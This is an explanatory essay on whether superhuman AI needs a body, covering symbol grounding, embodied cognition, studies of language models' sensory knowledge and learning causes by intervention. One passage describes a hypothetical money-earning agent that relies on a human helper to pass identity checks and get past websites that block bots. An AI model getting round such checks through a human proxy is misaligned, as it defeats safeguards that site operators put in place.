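# Could the need for a body limit superhuman intelligence, and what would connecting such a mind to a body involve?

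## What it means to say that intelligence needs a body

Embodied cognition is a family of views on which thinking depends on the body's senses, movements or needs as well as the brain. Philosophers and psychologists developed these views to explain human and animal minds, but they also apply to artificial intelligence. If thinking depends on a body, a computer program without one may face limits that no amount of computing power would remove.

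Events in 2026 gave both sides of the argument some support. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859 (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The volunteers who maintain the proof-checking software certified the proof a day later (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In the same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave leading AI models control of a simulated humanoid robot, and in 90 attempts they got five dishes into a dishwasher rack (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026).

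The contrast is a little narrower than it looks. The models that failed at the dishwasher had a simulated body but lacked the skill to use it. A robot trained for such work can do better. The company Figure AI has shown a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions, although the technology news site The Decoder noted that there was no data on how often it fails. The puzzle concerns general-purpose AI models, which can now help to settle famous problems in mathematics but still struggle to handle a plate.

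### Language models and robots

Claude and its main competitors are language models. Their developers first train them to predict text, and now usually images too, and then to follow instructions and use tools such as a web browser. A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it needs more equipment to move anything in the world.

Sensors, such as cameras and fingertip pressure pads, measure the world or the body. Actuators move something, and in most robots they are electric motors at the joints. Sensors and actuators work together in a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person reaching for a cup goes through this cycle many times, correcting the hand's path before the fingers close. According to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, Figure's robot has fingertip sensors that detect forces as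 light as three grams, and the part of its software that connects the sensors to the joints turns new readings into new commands 200 times a second.

A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It can be a single line of code, but in current robots it is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Some policies, called vision-language-action models, are trained on data from robots to turn camera images and a written instruction straight into movements. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with general-purpose models like Claude, which were not built for robots but which researchers have recently used to control them. A language model can also choose what to do while a policy produces the movements. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested models up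 to Claude Mythos Preview and found that they could not control a humanoid without a pretrained policy.

### Intelligence and superhuman intelligence

Psychologists have never agreed on what intelligence is. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) review the main proposals, from Charles Spearman's general factor behind all test scores (1904) and Louis Thurstone's seven primary abilities (1938) to later accounts based on processing speed or working memory capacity. Most of them involve problem-solving. For a question about machines, the plainest and most useful definition of intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals.

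Its advantage is that it leaves the question open. The psychologist Howard Gardner counts skilled control of one's own body as an intelligence in its own right, which makes a mind without limbs less intelligent by definition and leaves nothing to investigate. A definition can also favor the opposite answer. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. None of these explicitly includes a body, and they argue that a program could have all four. They concede that other definitions might lead to other conclusions, and a defender of embodied cognition would probably begin by disputing their list.

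Superhuman intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals far better than the best humans in a specified field. Chess programs have had it in chess for decades. Superhuman intelligence in all fields is harder to define. If "all fields" includes setting a broken leg with one's own hands, a mind without hands fails no matter how well it thinks. It seems fairer to ask how well such a mind would understand the fracture, plan the treatment and direct the people or machines carrying it out, and whether lacking a body had made it worse at any of this.

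### What counts as a body

The word "body" is at least as hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) calls cognition embodied when aspects of the body "beyond the brain" play a significant part in it, either as a cause or as a physical component. The definition has to exclude the brain because everything that thinks runs on something physical. If brains and computer chips counted as bodies, the claim that intelligence needs a body would be true but would rule nothing out.

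A body is a physical thing, other than the computing hardware, through which a mind senses its surroundings and acts on them, so that its actions change what it senses next. A mind is embodied if it has such a body. Some examples are hard to classify under this definition.

A server with a network connection is the most important of them, since it is where language models run. Ma and Narayanan imagine an AI agent on a server that browses the internet, keeps files as its memory and writes its own tools. Its task is to earn a certain sum of money in a fixed time, which it does by selling code fixes and data processing and tracking which pays best. The agent senses and acts, and its actions affect what it encounters next, but all of this happens in data. Ma and Narayanan argue that the server's weight and temperature have no influence on the computation. As far as reasoning goes, they seem to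 be right, since a flood in the server room would stop the program but wouldn't change how it reasons. So the server serves as the brain, and there is no body. However, the agent relies on a cooperative human to transfer the money, pass the identity checks and get it past websites that block bots, so it is making use of that human's body. The thought experiment therefore describes a mind that needs no body of its own but still depends on someone else's.

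A character in a simulated world can have a working loop of sensing and acting, and can learn from it. Figure trained its robot's movements in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel, because such skills can transfer to a physical machine. Some simulated characters learn nothing from what happens to them. Colarossi's *Focusing On The Brain, Ignoring the Body* (2013) gives the example of the video game *The Sims*, whose characters appear to eat, sleep and go to work but only execute the steps that programmers gave them. Even when a simulated character can learn, its body is still computation, and its world contains only the physics that somebody wrote into it.

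Sources differ on whether embodiment includes having a virtual body. *China's Embodied AI* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Chinese effort to develop intelligence through the interaction of body, brain and environment, in both physical and virtual forms. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as presence in the physical world, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe it as either virtual or physical. It is clearer to say that the character has a virtual body but no physical one, and to ask whether a virtual body would be enough for each argument that intelligence needs a body.

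A thermostat passes the test. It has a thermometer and a switch, it sits in a particular room, and by turning on the heating it changes the temperature it will measure next. Nobody thinks a thermostat is intelligent, so having a body is not enough for intelligence. The example is also a problem for the claim that intelligence needs a body, because an engineer could meet such a weak requirement by wiring a thermometer and a heater to the server. People who make that claim must have a more demanding requirement in mind, and they need to say how demanding it is.

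The last example is a fleet of a hundred drones controlled by one program. It has sensors in a hundred places and no single point of view, and it can lose ten of its members and carry on. The definition doesn't require a body to be a single connected object, so the fleet has a body, though an odd one. This matters because of a thesis that the newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Embodied Cognition*, calls conceptualization: the concepts an organism can acquire depend on the kind of body it has, so creatures with different bodies would understand their surroundings differently. If that is correct, a mind that had only ever flown drones might find "within arm's reach" a strange idea and have other ideas that no human shares, but it would still have a body. Needing a body is therefore different from needing a *human* body, though arguments that intelligence needs a body often use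 examples that are about needing a human one.

### Where the idea came from

Embodied cognition began as opposition to the idea that thought is symbol processing, the leading view in the sciences of the mind from the middle of the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view as one in which the senses turn a stimulus into symbols, and rules transform the symbols step by step into a sentence, the solution to a problem or a three-dimensional picture of the scene. In 1976 the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stated a strong form of it, the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a machine that stores and rearranges symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. On this view, the program could run on neurons or silicon, because the material makes no difference.

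Even if thinking is computation that can run on any hardware, it doesn't follow that the body makes no difference. A program for walking can run on any computer, but it can't make anything walk without legs. Thinking could likewise be computation and still need a body to supply it with material, and the milder versions of the view that intelligence needs a body combine these two claims.

The main philosophical source is the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), he argued that people meet the world through a "lived body" that is already dealing with it, rather than first receiving raw sensations and then interpreting them. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this tradition to criticize artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The AI programs of the day were largely lists of rules, and Dreyfus argued that no such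 list captures the bodily skill or the sense of what matters that people rely on in ordinary situations.

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks brought the objection into engineering. In "Intelligence without representation", he advocated robots that respond directly to their surroundings instead of planning from a detailed internal model. Ma and Narayanan summarise the position as the view that intelligence strictly requires only perception and action, and that everything else helps make the task manageable. In the same year Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued in *The Embodied Mind* that cognition arises from an organism's own sensing and moving. Later writers in their tradition tied cognition closely to the processes by which living things keep themselves alive.

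Unlike the programs Dreyfus criticized, language models are neural networks, and nobody wrote the rules they follow. His objection about rules would therefore need a good deal of revision to apply to Claude. Many researchers in embodied cognition had welcomed neural networks as an alternative to symbol processing. But his objection about the missing body still applies, since a language model can run on any suitable hardware and has learned mostly from text that other people wrote.

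Merleau-Ponty's subject was conscious experience, and writers in his tradition tend to move from claims about experience to claims about intelligence without saying so. Colarossi, for example, starts from the idea that experience requires a lived body, infers that a program can never know what it is like to see red, and concludes that a program "cannot reason". The last step follows only if reasoning requires experience. Colarossi offers little independent support for that premise, and mentions in passing that programs can defeat grandmasters at chess. A proof is valid whether or not its finder experienced anything. Ma and Narayanan treat consciousness and emotion as features of human intelligence, not of intelligence as such. Whether a machine without a body could be conscious is a serious question, but the answer would not tell us what the machine can do unless someone first showed that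 reasoning requires experience.

### Four claims

The claim that intelligence needs a body can mean at least four different things, even if we set consciousness aside. Evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim about meaning is that without senses and action, a mind's symbols don't refer to anything. In a language model, the word "cup" would be connected to "saucer" and "tea" but not to any actual cup. The connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for is called grounding. If the claim is true, a superhuman mind without a body could produce correct proofs and sound advice without knowing what they were about, though its human readers would know.

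The claim about learning is that a mind must act in the world to become intelligent, whether or not it needs a body afterwards. CSET's report suggests that many in China are working from a similar idea, since they see robots as a way to reach general intelligence as well as a product to sell. If the claim is true, a superhuman mind would have to learn in a body, but its makers could then copy the trained mind onto as many servers as they liked.

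According to the claim about constitution, the body does part of the thinking, rather than only helping the brain think. For example, children are better at working out a quarter of eight when they can move pieces of a pie around than when they only look at them. The pieces and the moving hands could be aids to a calculation in the brain or parts of the calculation itself, and only the second reading fits the claim. If the claim is true, a superhuman mind on a server would lack part of what it needs to think, and would have to find a substitute or go without the abilities that depend on it.

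The most modest claim, about reach, is that a mind can think well without a body but can know and achieve less. If so, a superhuman mind would be limited by what it could measure and move, however good its reasoning. It would depend on others to act for it physically, as Ma and Narayanan's imaginary agent depends on its human helper.

People who seem to disagree about bodies are sometimes defending different items on this list. Ma and Narayanan accept that symbols need grounding but deny that grounding takes a body, because they think a digital environment with consistent rules can supply it. It is less clear which item Pothos and Widdows are defending. They attribute the current limits of chatbots to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness, and they name embodiment among the ingredients of humanity's highest accomplishments, such as complex scientific theories. If this is a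 claim about reach, it is compatible with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a language model helped to find, but if it is about what thinking at that level requires, it has looked much less secure since November 2026.

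## Whether symbols can have meaning for a mind without senses

The claim about meaning is that a mind that had never sensed or acted on anything would have symbols that were about nothing. The best-known argument for it comes from *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, a 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that each definition leads only to more words that need looking up. A learner who already spoke English might manage it, since scholars have deciphered ancient languages by drawing on their own language and their knowledge of the world. But Harnad thought that nobody could learn a first language this way, and that a program that only manipulates symbols faces much the same task.

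Harnad built on the Chinese room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker could have written. He still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either.

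One response, the robot reply, is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that things in the world affect its symbols and its symbols move things. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The person inside could process them, and send out the symbols that moved the arms, without knowing what any of them were for. The Chinese room is therefore a poor argument for needing a body, because if Searle is right, running a program isn't enough for understanding, whether on a server or in a robot.

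Harnad was more hopeful about robots, although he agreed that plugging a camera into a finished symbol system wouldn't be enough. The hard part is picking out the things that the symbols refer to. In his proposal, a mind first forms copies of what reaches its senses, such as the many shapes that horses cast on the retina. It then learns which features reliably separate horses from mules and everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. Harnad suggested using a neural network for this step, which would learn from the copies and from feedback on their names. Once a mind has some names, it can combine them to define others. Someone who knew horses and stripes but had never seen a zebra could recognise one from the description "a horse with stripes".

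In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models. Two people on separate desert islands talk by telegraph, and a very clever octopus taps the cable between them. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and reply in one person's place. It handles small talk well. Then the other person says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't work out a useful answer.

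Of the two thought experiments, only the octopus suggests a limit on intelligence, if intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals. The octopus fails at a task, whereas Searle's room always gives perfect answers, so its users lose nothing even if nothing in it understands Chinese.

### The argument in steps

To get from these thought experiments to a limit on superhuman intelligence, the argument needs something like the following steps:

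1. A mind without senses or action can connect its symbols only to other symbols.
2. A symbol means something to a mind only if it connects at some point to something other than symbols.
3. So the symbols of a mind without senses or action mean nothing to it.
4. A mind whose symbols mean nothing to it can't solve problems and reach goals far better than the best humans.
5. So a mind without senses or action can't have superhuman intelligence.

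Even if all of this holds, the argument applies in full only to a mind that has had only text. Harnad's network would learn names from sensory copies and corrections, and training on captioned photographs is a similar procedure. His behavioural test for grounding is whether a system can tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, none of which requires hands. So a model trained on millions of pictures might have made good progress towards grounding, in Harnad's sense, without ever having moved anything.

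The octopus also has less to learn from than a language model. It has overheard two people chatting, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from an amount of text that would take a person about 20,000 years to read (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*). A good deal of that text is about animals, weapons and emergencies, and current models give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that current models have also been trained on images and human corrections, and so have learned from more than the form of language. But then their argument doesn't apply to the models people use.

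### Thinking with no senses at all

Mathematical symbols are the obvious candidates for symbols that mean something without a connection to anything else. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything or form mental images. His standard is strict because he counts as sensing any input from outside, any sensory experience and any picture-like representation, including a feeling of where one's limbs are.

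An early version of the idea comes from the Persian philosopher Avicenna, who in the eleventh century described a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought this man would be sure that he existed but not that he had a body. Chalmers points out that the man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes, and he might feel the position of his arms.

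Chalmers imagines an AI system with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. This seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. The main candidate is the view that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations, which the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou has defended for human beings. Chalmers replies that the evidence supports this for some human concepts, such as red, but much less for numbers, and that even Barsalou allows that an AI system might have concepts of another kind. He gives a similar answer to the view that all thinking involves the body. He finds it perhaps plausible that arithmetic requires mental action, but far less plausible that it requires the ability to move.

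Chalmers then works out what a pure thinker could think about, and what would change if it could also send and receive language:

| Subject of the thought | With no input at all | With language as well |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, logic, one's own thinking | Yes, though geometry is a harder case | Yes |
| Causes, laws, chance, truth | Yes | Yes |
| The physical world in mathematical terms | As speculation, with little evidence | Yes, including facts learned from others |
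| A particular person or substance, such as Barack Obama or water | Only through a general description | Yes |
| "That one over there" | No | Only by picking up someone else's "that" |
| Red, loud, painful | Incompletely | Incompletely |
| Walking, dancing, riding a bicycle | In theory only | In theory only |

Space is a difficult case. Chalmers suspects that part of the ordinary concept of space comes from seeing and feeling it, so a pure thinker might have only the mathematical part.

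The argument is weakest where it moves from what we can imagine to what is possible, because people can imagine things that turn out to be impossible for reasons they hadn't noticed. Chalmers calls his own argument a brisk overview, and he thinks a human born without any working senses would very likely never begin to think. Still, someone who says that "two" is meaningless without senses needs to explain what the senses would add. Claude isn't a pure thinker, since it takes in text and images, but it is hard to see what a photograph could have taught it about prime numbers. The requirement that every symbol connect to something outside looks wrong for mathematics and logic, though it is much more plausible for "red".

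### Meaning handed on in words

Most subjects depend on the senses more than prime numbers do and less than the colour red does. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, yet people can think about him because a chain of witnesses and writers connects him to the name they use. Chalmers argues that a mind with language but no other senses could think about Obama or water in the same way. Obama helped to cause the sentences that contain his name, and those sentences helped to cause the mind's thoughts. If he is right, a mind without senses can have symbols that connect to things in the world, because the people who supplied its language could sense those things.

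This proposed solution may not apply to neural networks, which may not even have the problem. Harnad didn't count them as symbol systems, because their patterns of connections don't combine according to explicit rules. Language models turn words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and compute with those. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) argue that the problem still arises, because vectors that relate only to other vectors are no more connected to the world than the words in Harnad's dictionary, which are defined only by other words.

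Mollo and Millière think that some language models can have internal states that really are about things in the world. They call this referential grounding and treat it as the central one of five things that researchers have called grounding. Sensorimotor grounding, a connection to seeing and moving, is a separate item on their list. According to the summary of their argument in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), historical and causal relations to the world can give a model referential grounding even if it has learned only from language. Part of the case rests on the training that follows text prediction, in which people judge a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the answers those people prefer. If people prefer true answers, this training favours internal states that track the world and not only which words usually follow others.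 Mollo and Millière allow that some models may achieve referential grounding in limited domains without human feedback.

People don't always prefer true answers. A rater may reward a confident tone, and then the training favours states that track what sounds right. Mollo and Millière also deliberately leave open whether the models understand language. But a superhuman mind doesn't have to settle that question to give advice that works for actual cups.

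Some researchers go further and suggest that language can serve such a mind as a substitute body, because the people who wrote the text drew on physical experiences such as burning a finger or carrying heavy shopping. Harnad's zebra example supports a version of this, since a description can pass grounding from one word to another. But the person in his example had already seen horses, while a mind with only text would have to rely on other people's experience of them.

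It would also miss whatever people don't write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for knowledge that is hard to put into words, and much bodily skill seems to be tacit. Ma and Narayanan reply that digital signals can be as detailed as anyone likes. According to the sampling theorem, someone who measures a sound at twice its highest frequency can rebuild it exactly. Their reply covers recordings but not text, since a sentence about a trumpet leaves out most of its sound.

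### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan also make their own argument that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. They start from five published definitions of intelligence, from psychologist David Wechsler's (1958) to computer scientist François Chollet's (2019). They argue that anything with their four properties would satisfy all five definitions, and then ask what each property requires.

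They argue that prediction doesn't require grounding, because language models predict text very well from statistics alone. Motivation does require it, because an agent pursuing a goal must rank some situations above others, and the statistics of symbols contain no such ranking. The ranking has to come from outside the symbols, for example from the preferences of human raters. To understand causes, an agent must act in surroundings with consistent rules and see what changes. To learn from experience, it needs grounding to tell good results from bad ones, and a method for finding better ones. That method can be trial and error inside a computer, which has already produced superhuman players of chess and Go. Three of the four properties therefore need grounding, but a digital environment can supply it, so none of them needs a body.

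This conclusion follows largely from the definitions. Ma and Narayanan define an agent as something that senses and acts in an environment, which may consist of data. They count only physical presence as embodiment, so it follows almost immediately that an agent can sense and act without a body. Someone who thinks that reading a file isn't sensing will object to the definition of an agent, and won't find a reason to change their mind in the rest of the paper.

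The definition of grounding causes a different problem. In chess, a bishop is whatever moves diagonally under the rules, so a program that knows the rules knows everything "bishop" means. An agent on the internet could ground "file" and "password" in much the same way by using them. It couldn't ground "cup" this way, because cups aren't part of the internet, so it would have to rely on words and pictures from people who have handled them. Ma and Narayanan say that their argument doesn't depend on whether text alone can ground meaning. This seems right for intelligence inside a digital environment, but that question matters a great deal for a mind that is supposed to give advice about the physical world. They also say that a reward must have a basis in real-world usefulness to lead to intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with their examples of chess and Go.

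Their case against needing a body is stronger than their case for needing grounding. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, a single bodiless agent with all four would prove that bodies aren't necessary. To prove that grounding is necessary, they would have to rule out every other way of being intelligent, but they show only that prediction by itself satisfies none of the five definitions. They perhaps concede too much to their opponents when they say that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems because a rich enough digital environment is so hard to build. In mathematics, at least, events later in 2026 contradicted that prediction.

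### What language models know about the senses

If text conveys bodily experience, it should be possible to measure how much. Xu and colleagues compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with people's ratings. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had learned from text only, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 had also learned from images. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Some questions asked, for example, how exciting a word is, or how good or bad the thing it stands for is. Others asked how much people experience the thing through each of six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, or through movements of five parts of the body.

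The models agreed with people less on questions about the senses and movement than on non-sensory questions. Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory questions, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. All six of those results on the senses and movement came from GPT-4. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports that GPT-4's typical correlation with the human averages was 0.77 on the non-sensory questions and 0.57 on the sensory and motor ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

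When the questions about the senses asked how far "you" experience each thing, the models responded that they had no body. The researchers therefore changed "you" to "human beings", so the test measures a model's knowledge of human experience. A low score shows gaps in that knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model's word "flower" refers to nothing.

Learning from images may help. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on questions closely related to sight, and this relation accounts for about 70% of the variation in its gains, compared with 26% for Google's pair of models. However, the models in each pair differ in much more than their exposure to images, and later results are less encouraging. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), models that could process images matched human ratings of visual experience no better than models that could not. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding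 of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), models with vision did no better than their text-only counterparts on a task about sensory contrasts, and sometimes worse. BERT, an old text-only model, had the best score, 72%.

Model size seems to help more reliably. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), larger models came closer to the human pattern. There is also evidence that models contain more sensory information than they normally use. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, GPT-4o-mini, further on people's ratings. They then compared how the model and people arranged 1,572 words by sensory and bodily similarity. The match rose from 0.19 to 0.72, although the model had gained no new sense. A version trained only on Dutch sensory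 ratings also got better at English ratings of movement, from 0.105 to 0.345. Part of the gain probably came from learning how to rate, because training in a question-and-answer format helped much less. But a model couldn't place new words correctly unless it already had a fair amount of information about the things they stand for.

Low prediction errors can overstate how much sensory meaning a model learns from text. In *Words that make SENSE* (2026), a simple statistical method predicted human sensory ratings from representations of words that a model had learned from text alone, with the smallest errors for taste and smell. It would be surprising if text conveyed smells better than sights. A more likely explanation, which Wu and colleagues give in another context, is that people rate most words close to zero for taste and smell, so a prediction close to zero is rarely far off.

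The newest models have the same weakness in a different form. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers gave each model 293 abstract nouns, like "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind. The models mentioned feelings and inner states less often than people do, and produced more plain word associations. For each noun, the researchers calculated the share of answers in each category. The best model's shares had a correlation of 0.38 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. When the models directly rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, emotion and morality, the best reached 0.76, not far from the human ceiling of 0.87. The researchers also examined two small models more closely, Google's Gemma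 3 4B and 12B, and found that their ratings of sensory qualities lagged far behind people's.

The models largely know which words people connect with feelings and sensations, but when they answer freely, they don't draw on this knowledge as people do. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models trained only on text prediction came moderately closer to the human pattern. The later training, in which developers teach models how to talk, may therefore explain part of the gap.

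For superhuman intelligence, the most important result is that larger and more capable models were no closer to people on the free-answer test. If thinking well depended on grounding abstract words as humans do, more capable models should have been closer. Chalmers mentions a similar result from an earlier generation, in which the text-only version of GPT-4 and the version that could also process images got equal or very similar scores on most standardised exams. Because exams are written in words, they would not reveal a weakness that appears only when a model has to physically pick something up. But the similar scores are evidence against inferring a general limit on intelligence from a lack of sensory meaning.

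### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth learn a good deal about colour, almost entirely from what others tell them. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many know that red is closer to orange than to green and can reason about what gives things their colours. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who became blind early in life even share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people. It is hard to see where they could have learned this except from language.

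Blind people seem to acquire this knowledge by a different route. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a brain-scanning experiment in which blind and sighted people judged how similar colours were. Activity in the visual cortex reflected the similarities in sighted people, while activity in regions associated with language reflected them in blind people. The two groups do not differ in this way for every visual word. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, participants made fine distinctions between words such as "flash" and "sparkle", and the researchers found no especially large differences between the groups anywhere in the cortex. They also found no sign that the early visual areas took part, even in sighted people.

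Blind people can still touch a banana, smell it and hear someone peel it, so their success shows only that a person can learn much of what there is to know about one sense without having it. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people shared most of their knowledge of everyday things but differed in the details, especially for animals, which people mostly know by sight. In an older study described in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. Similarly, the language models contained information about feelings, but their output didn't mention them.

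The same paper describes a study of animal sizes by Kim and colleagues. Blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. An ordinary dairy cow weighs more than most bears, so if "larger" means heavier, as it reasonably can, the sighted group was wrong. Tests that score a mind by its agreement with sighted people will therefore sometimes count correct answers as mistakes.

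## Whether a mind must act in the world to learn about it

People give two main arguments that a mind must act in the world to become intelligent. They point to the minds that already exist, and they argue that nobody can learn what causes what just by watching.

### The argument from precedent

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that general intelligence requires embodiment, though embodiment may not be enough for it. They base this on the fact that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and on an evolutionary continuity they see between the complex behaviour of animals such as dolphins and chimpanzees and the more advanced behaviour of humans.

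The trouble with this argument is that evolution works only on things that survive and reproduce. It could never have produced a mind without a body, even if such minds are possible, so we would see the same record whether or not intelligence requires a body. Every intelligent animal has also needed to eat, so the same reasoning would support the claim that intelligence requires food. The record does show that growing up in a body is one way to become intelligent, which is a good reason for engineers to try it.

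The argument also depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Fellous and colleagues prefer to describe it as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce, and a program on a server isn't an organism. They allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, but suggest that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind. If intelligence is instead the ability to solve problems and reach goals, this distinction seems to add little, since a correct solution is correct whichever kind of intelligence produced it. Their definition of an embodied system also includes simulated ones, so a virtual body might be enough even if their hypothesis is right.

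### Watching and interfering

The argument about causes is stronger. Suppose someone has a record of a switch and a lamp at 100 random moments. Both were on 45 times, both were off 45 times, and on the other ten occasions only one of them was on. Of the 50 moments when the switch was on, the lamp was on in 45:

P(lamp | switch) = 45/50 = 0.9

The vertical bar means "given that", so this is the probability that the lamp is on given that the switch is on. The obvious explanation is that the switch powers the lamp through slightly unreliable wiring, but a light sensor beside the lamp could also be moving a motorised switch, or a timer could be running both. Each arrangement can produce exactly these records, so a million more records of the same kind wouldn't show which one is real.

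Forcing the switch on would help. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this is do(switch). Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, define it as replacing whatever normally sets a variable with a fixed value. If the switch powers the lamp, the lamp still comes on 90% of the time. If a timer runs both, the position of a forced switch reveals nothing about the timer. Say the timer is on half the time, and the lamp is on 90% of the time when the timer is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Then:

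P(lamp | do(switch)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Forcing the lamp on and watching the switch separates the two remaining arrangements:

| What connects them | Lamp on when the switch happens to be on | Lamp on after someone forces the switch on | Switch on after someone forces the lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch powers the lamp | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A light sensor moves the switch | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
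| A timer runs both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

It doesn't take many trials. If you force the switch at ten random moments and the lamp lights at least nine times, the switch is almost certainly responsible, because that would happen only about 1% of the time if the switch had no effect.

Observation alone can help identify causes. If the lamp always came on a second before the switch moved, the switch almost certainly didn't light it. Astronomers know that the Moon causes the tides even though they have never moved it, although their theory of gravity rests partly on experiments with objects that people can move. In many other cases, a mind that could only watch would be unable to work out the cause.

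### Whether the action has to be physical

The lamp example requires only that something other than the usual causes set the switch, and a program could do that over a network, without hands. An AI agent that deletes a line of code and reruns the tests is doing the same kind of experiment on software.

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models learn cause and effect by experimenting. In its simulated laboratory, crystals have properties such as temperature and radiation, and hidden equations determine how these properties affect one another and the crystal's frequency. The equations are randomly generated each time, so a model can't recall the answer from its training. The model sees some earlier measurements, changes properties of one crystal to see what happens, and then predicts the frequency of another crystal that follows the same equations.

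In the version with six variables, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from the earlier measurements alone. But it scored only 0.47 for recovering the causal links, on a scale where 1 means finding every link and inventing none. When it could also experiment, its score for links rose to 0.80, while its predictions fell to 80% correct. The two scores can differ because predicting the frequency requires only the equation for frequency, not the links between the other properties. Predicting what would happen after changing the temperature would require those links too.

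Even strong models did badly when they had to experiment without earlier measurements to narrow down the possibilities. The models typically used only about half of their permitted experiments, and those that failed often settled on explanations that contradicted their own data. Telling a smaller model to check its explanation against the data raised its success rate on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%. So the models struggled partly because they didn't know how to experiment well, a problem that a robot arm wouldn't have fixed.

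A mind can intervene in a simulation as often as it likes, but the results come from rules that somebody wrote. These experiments could reveal consequences of the rules that their writers had never noticed, but not whether the rules were wrong about the real world.

Records of other people's experiments don't have this drawback. In a drug trial, researchers assign the drug at random, which is equivalent to forcing the switch, and anyone who reads the results learns what the drug does. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) makes this point about language models. GPT-4 did substantially better than chance at judging which of two things causes the other, although it had never run an experiment. It had learned from scientists' descriptions of causes, which follow real causes because the scientists understood the systems they described.

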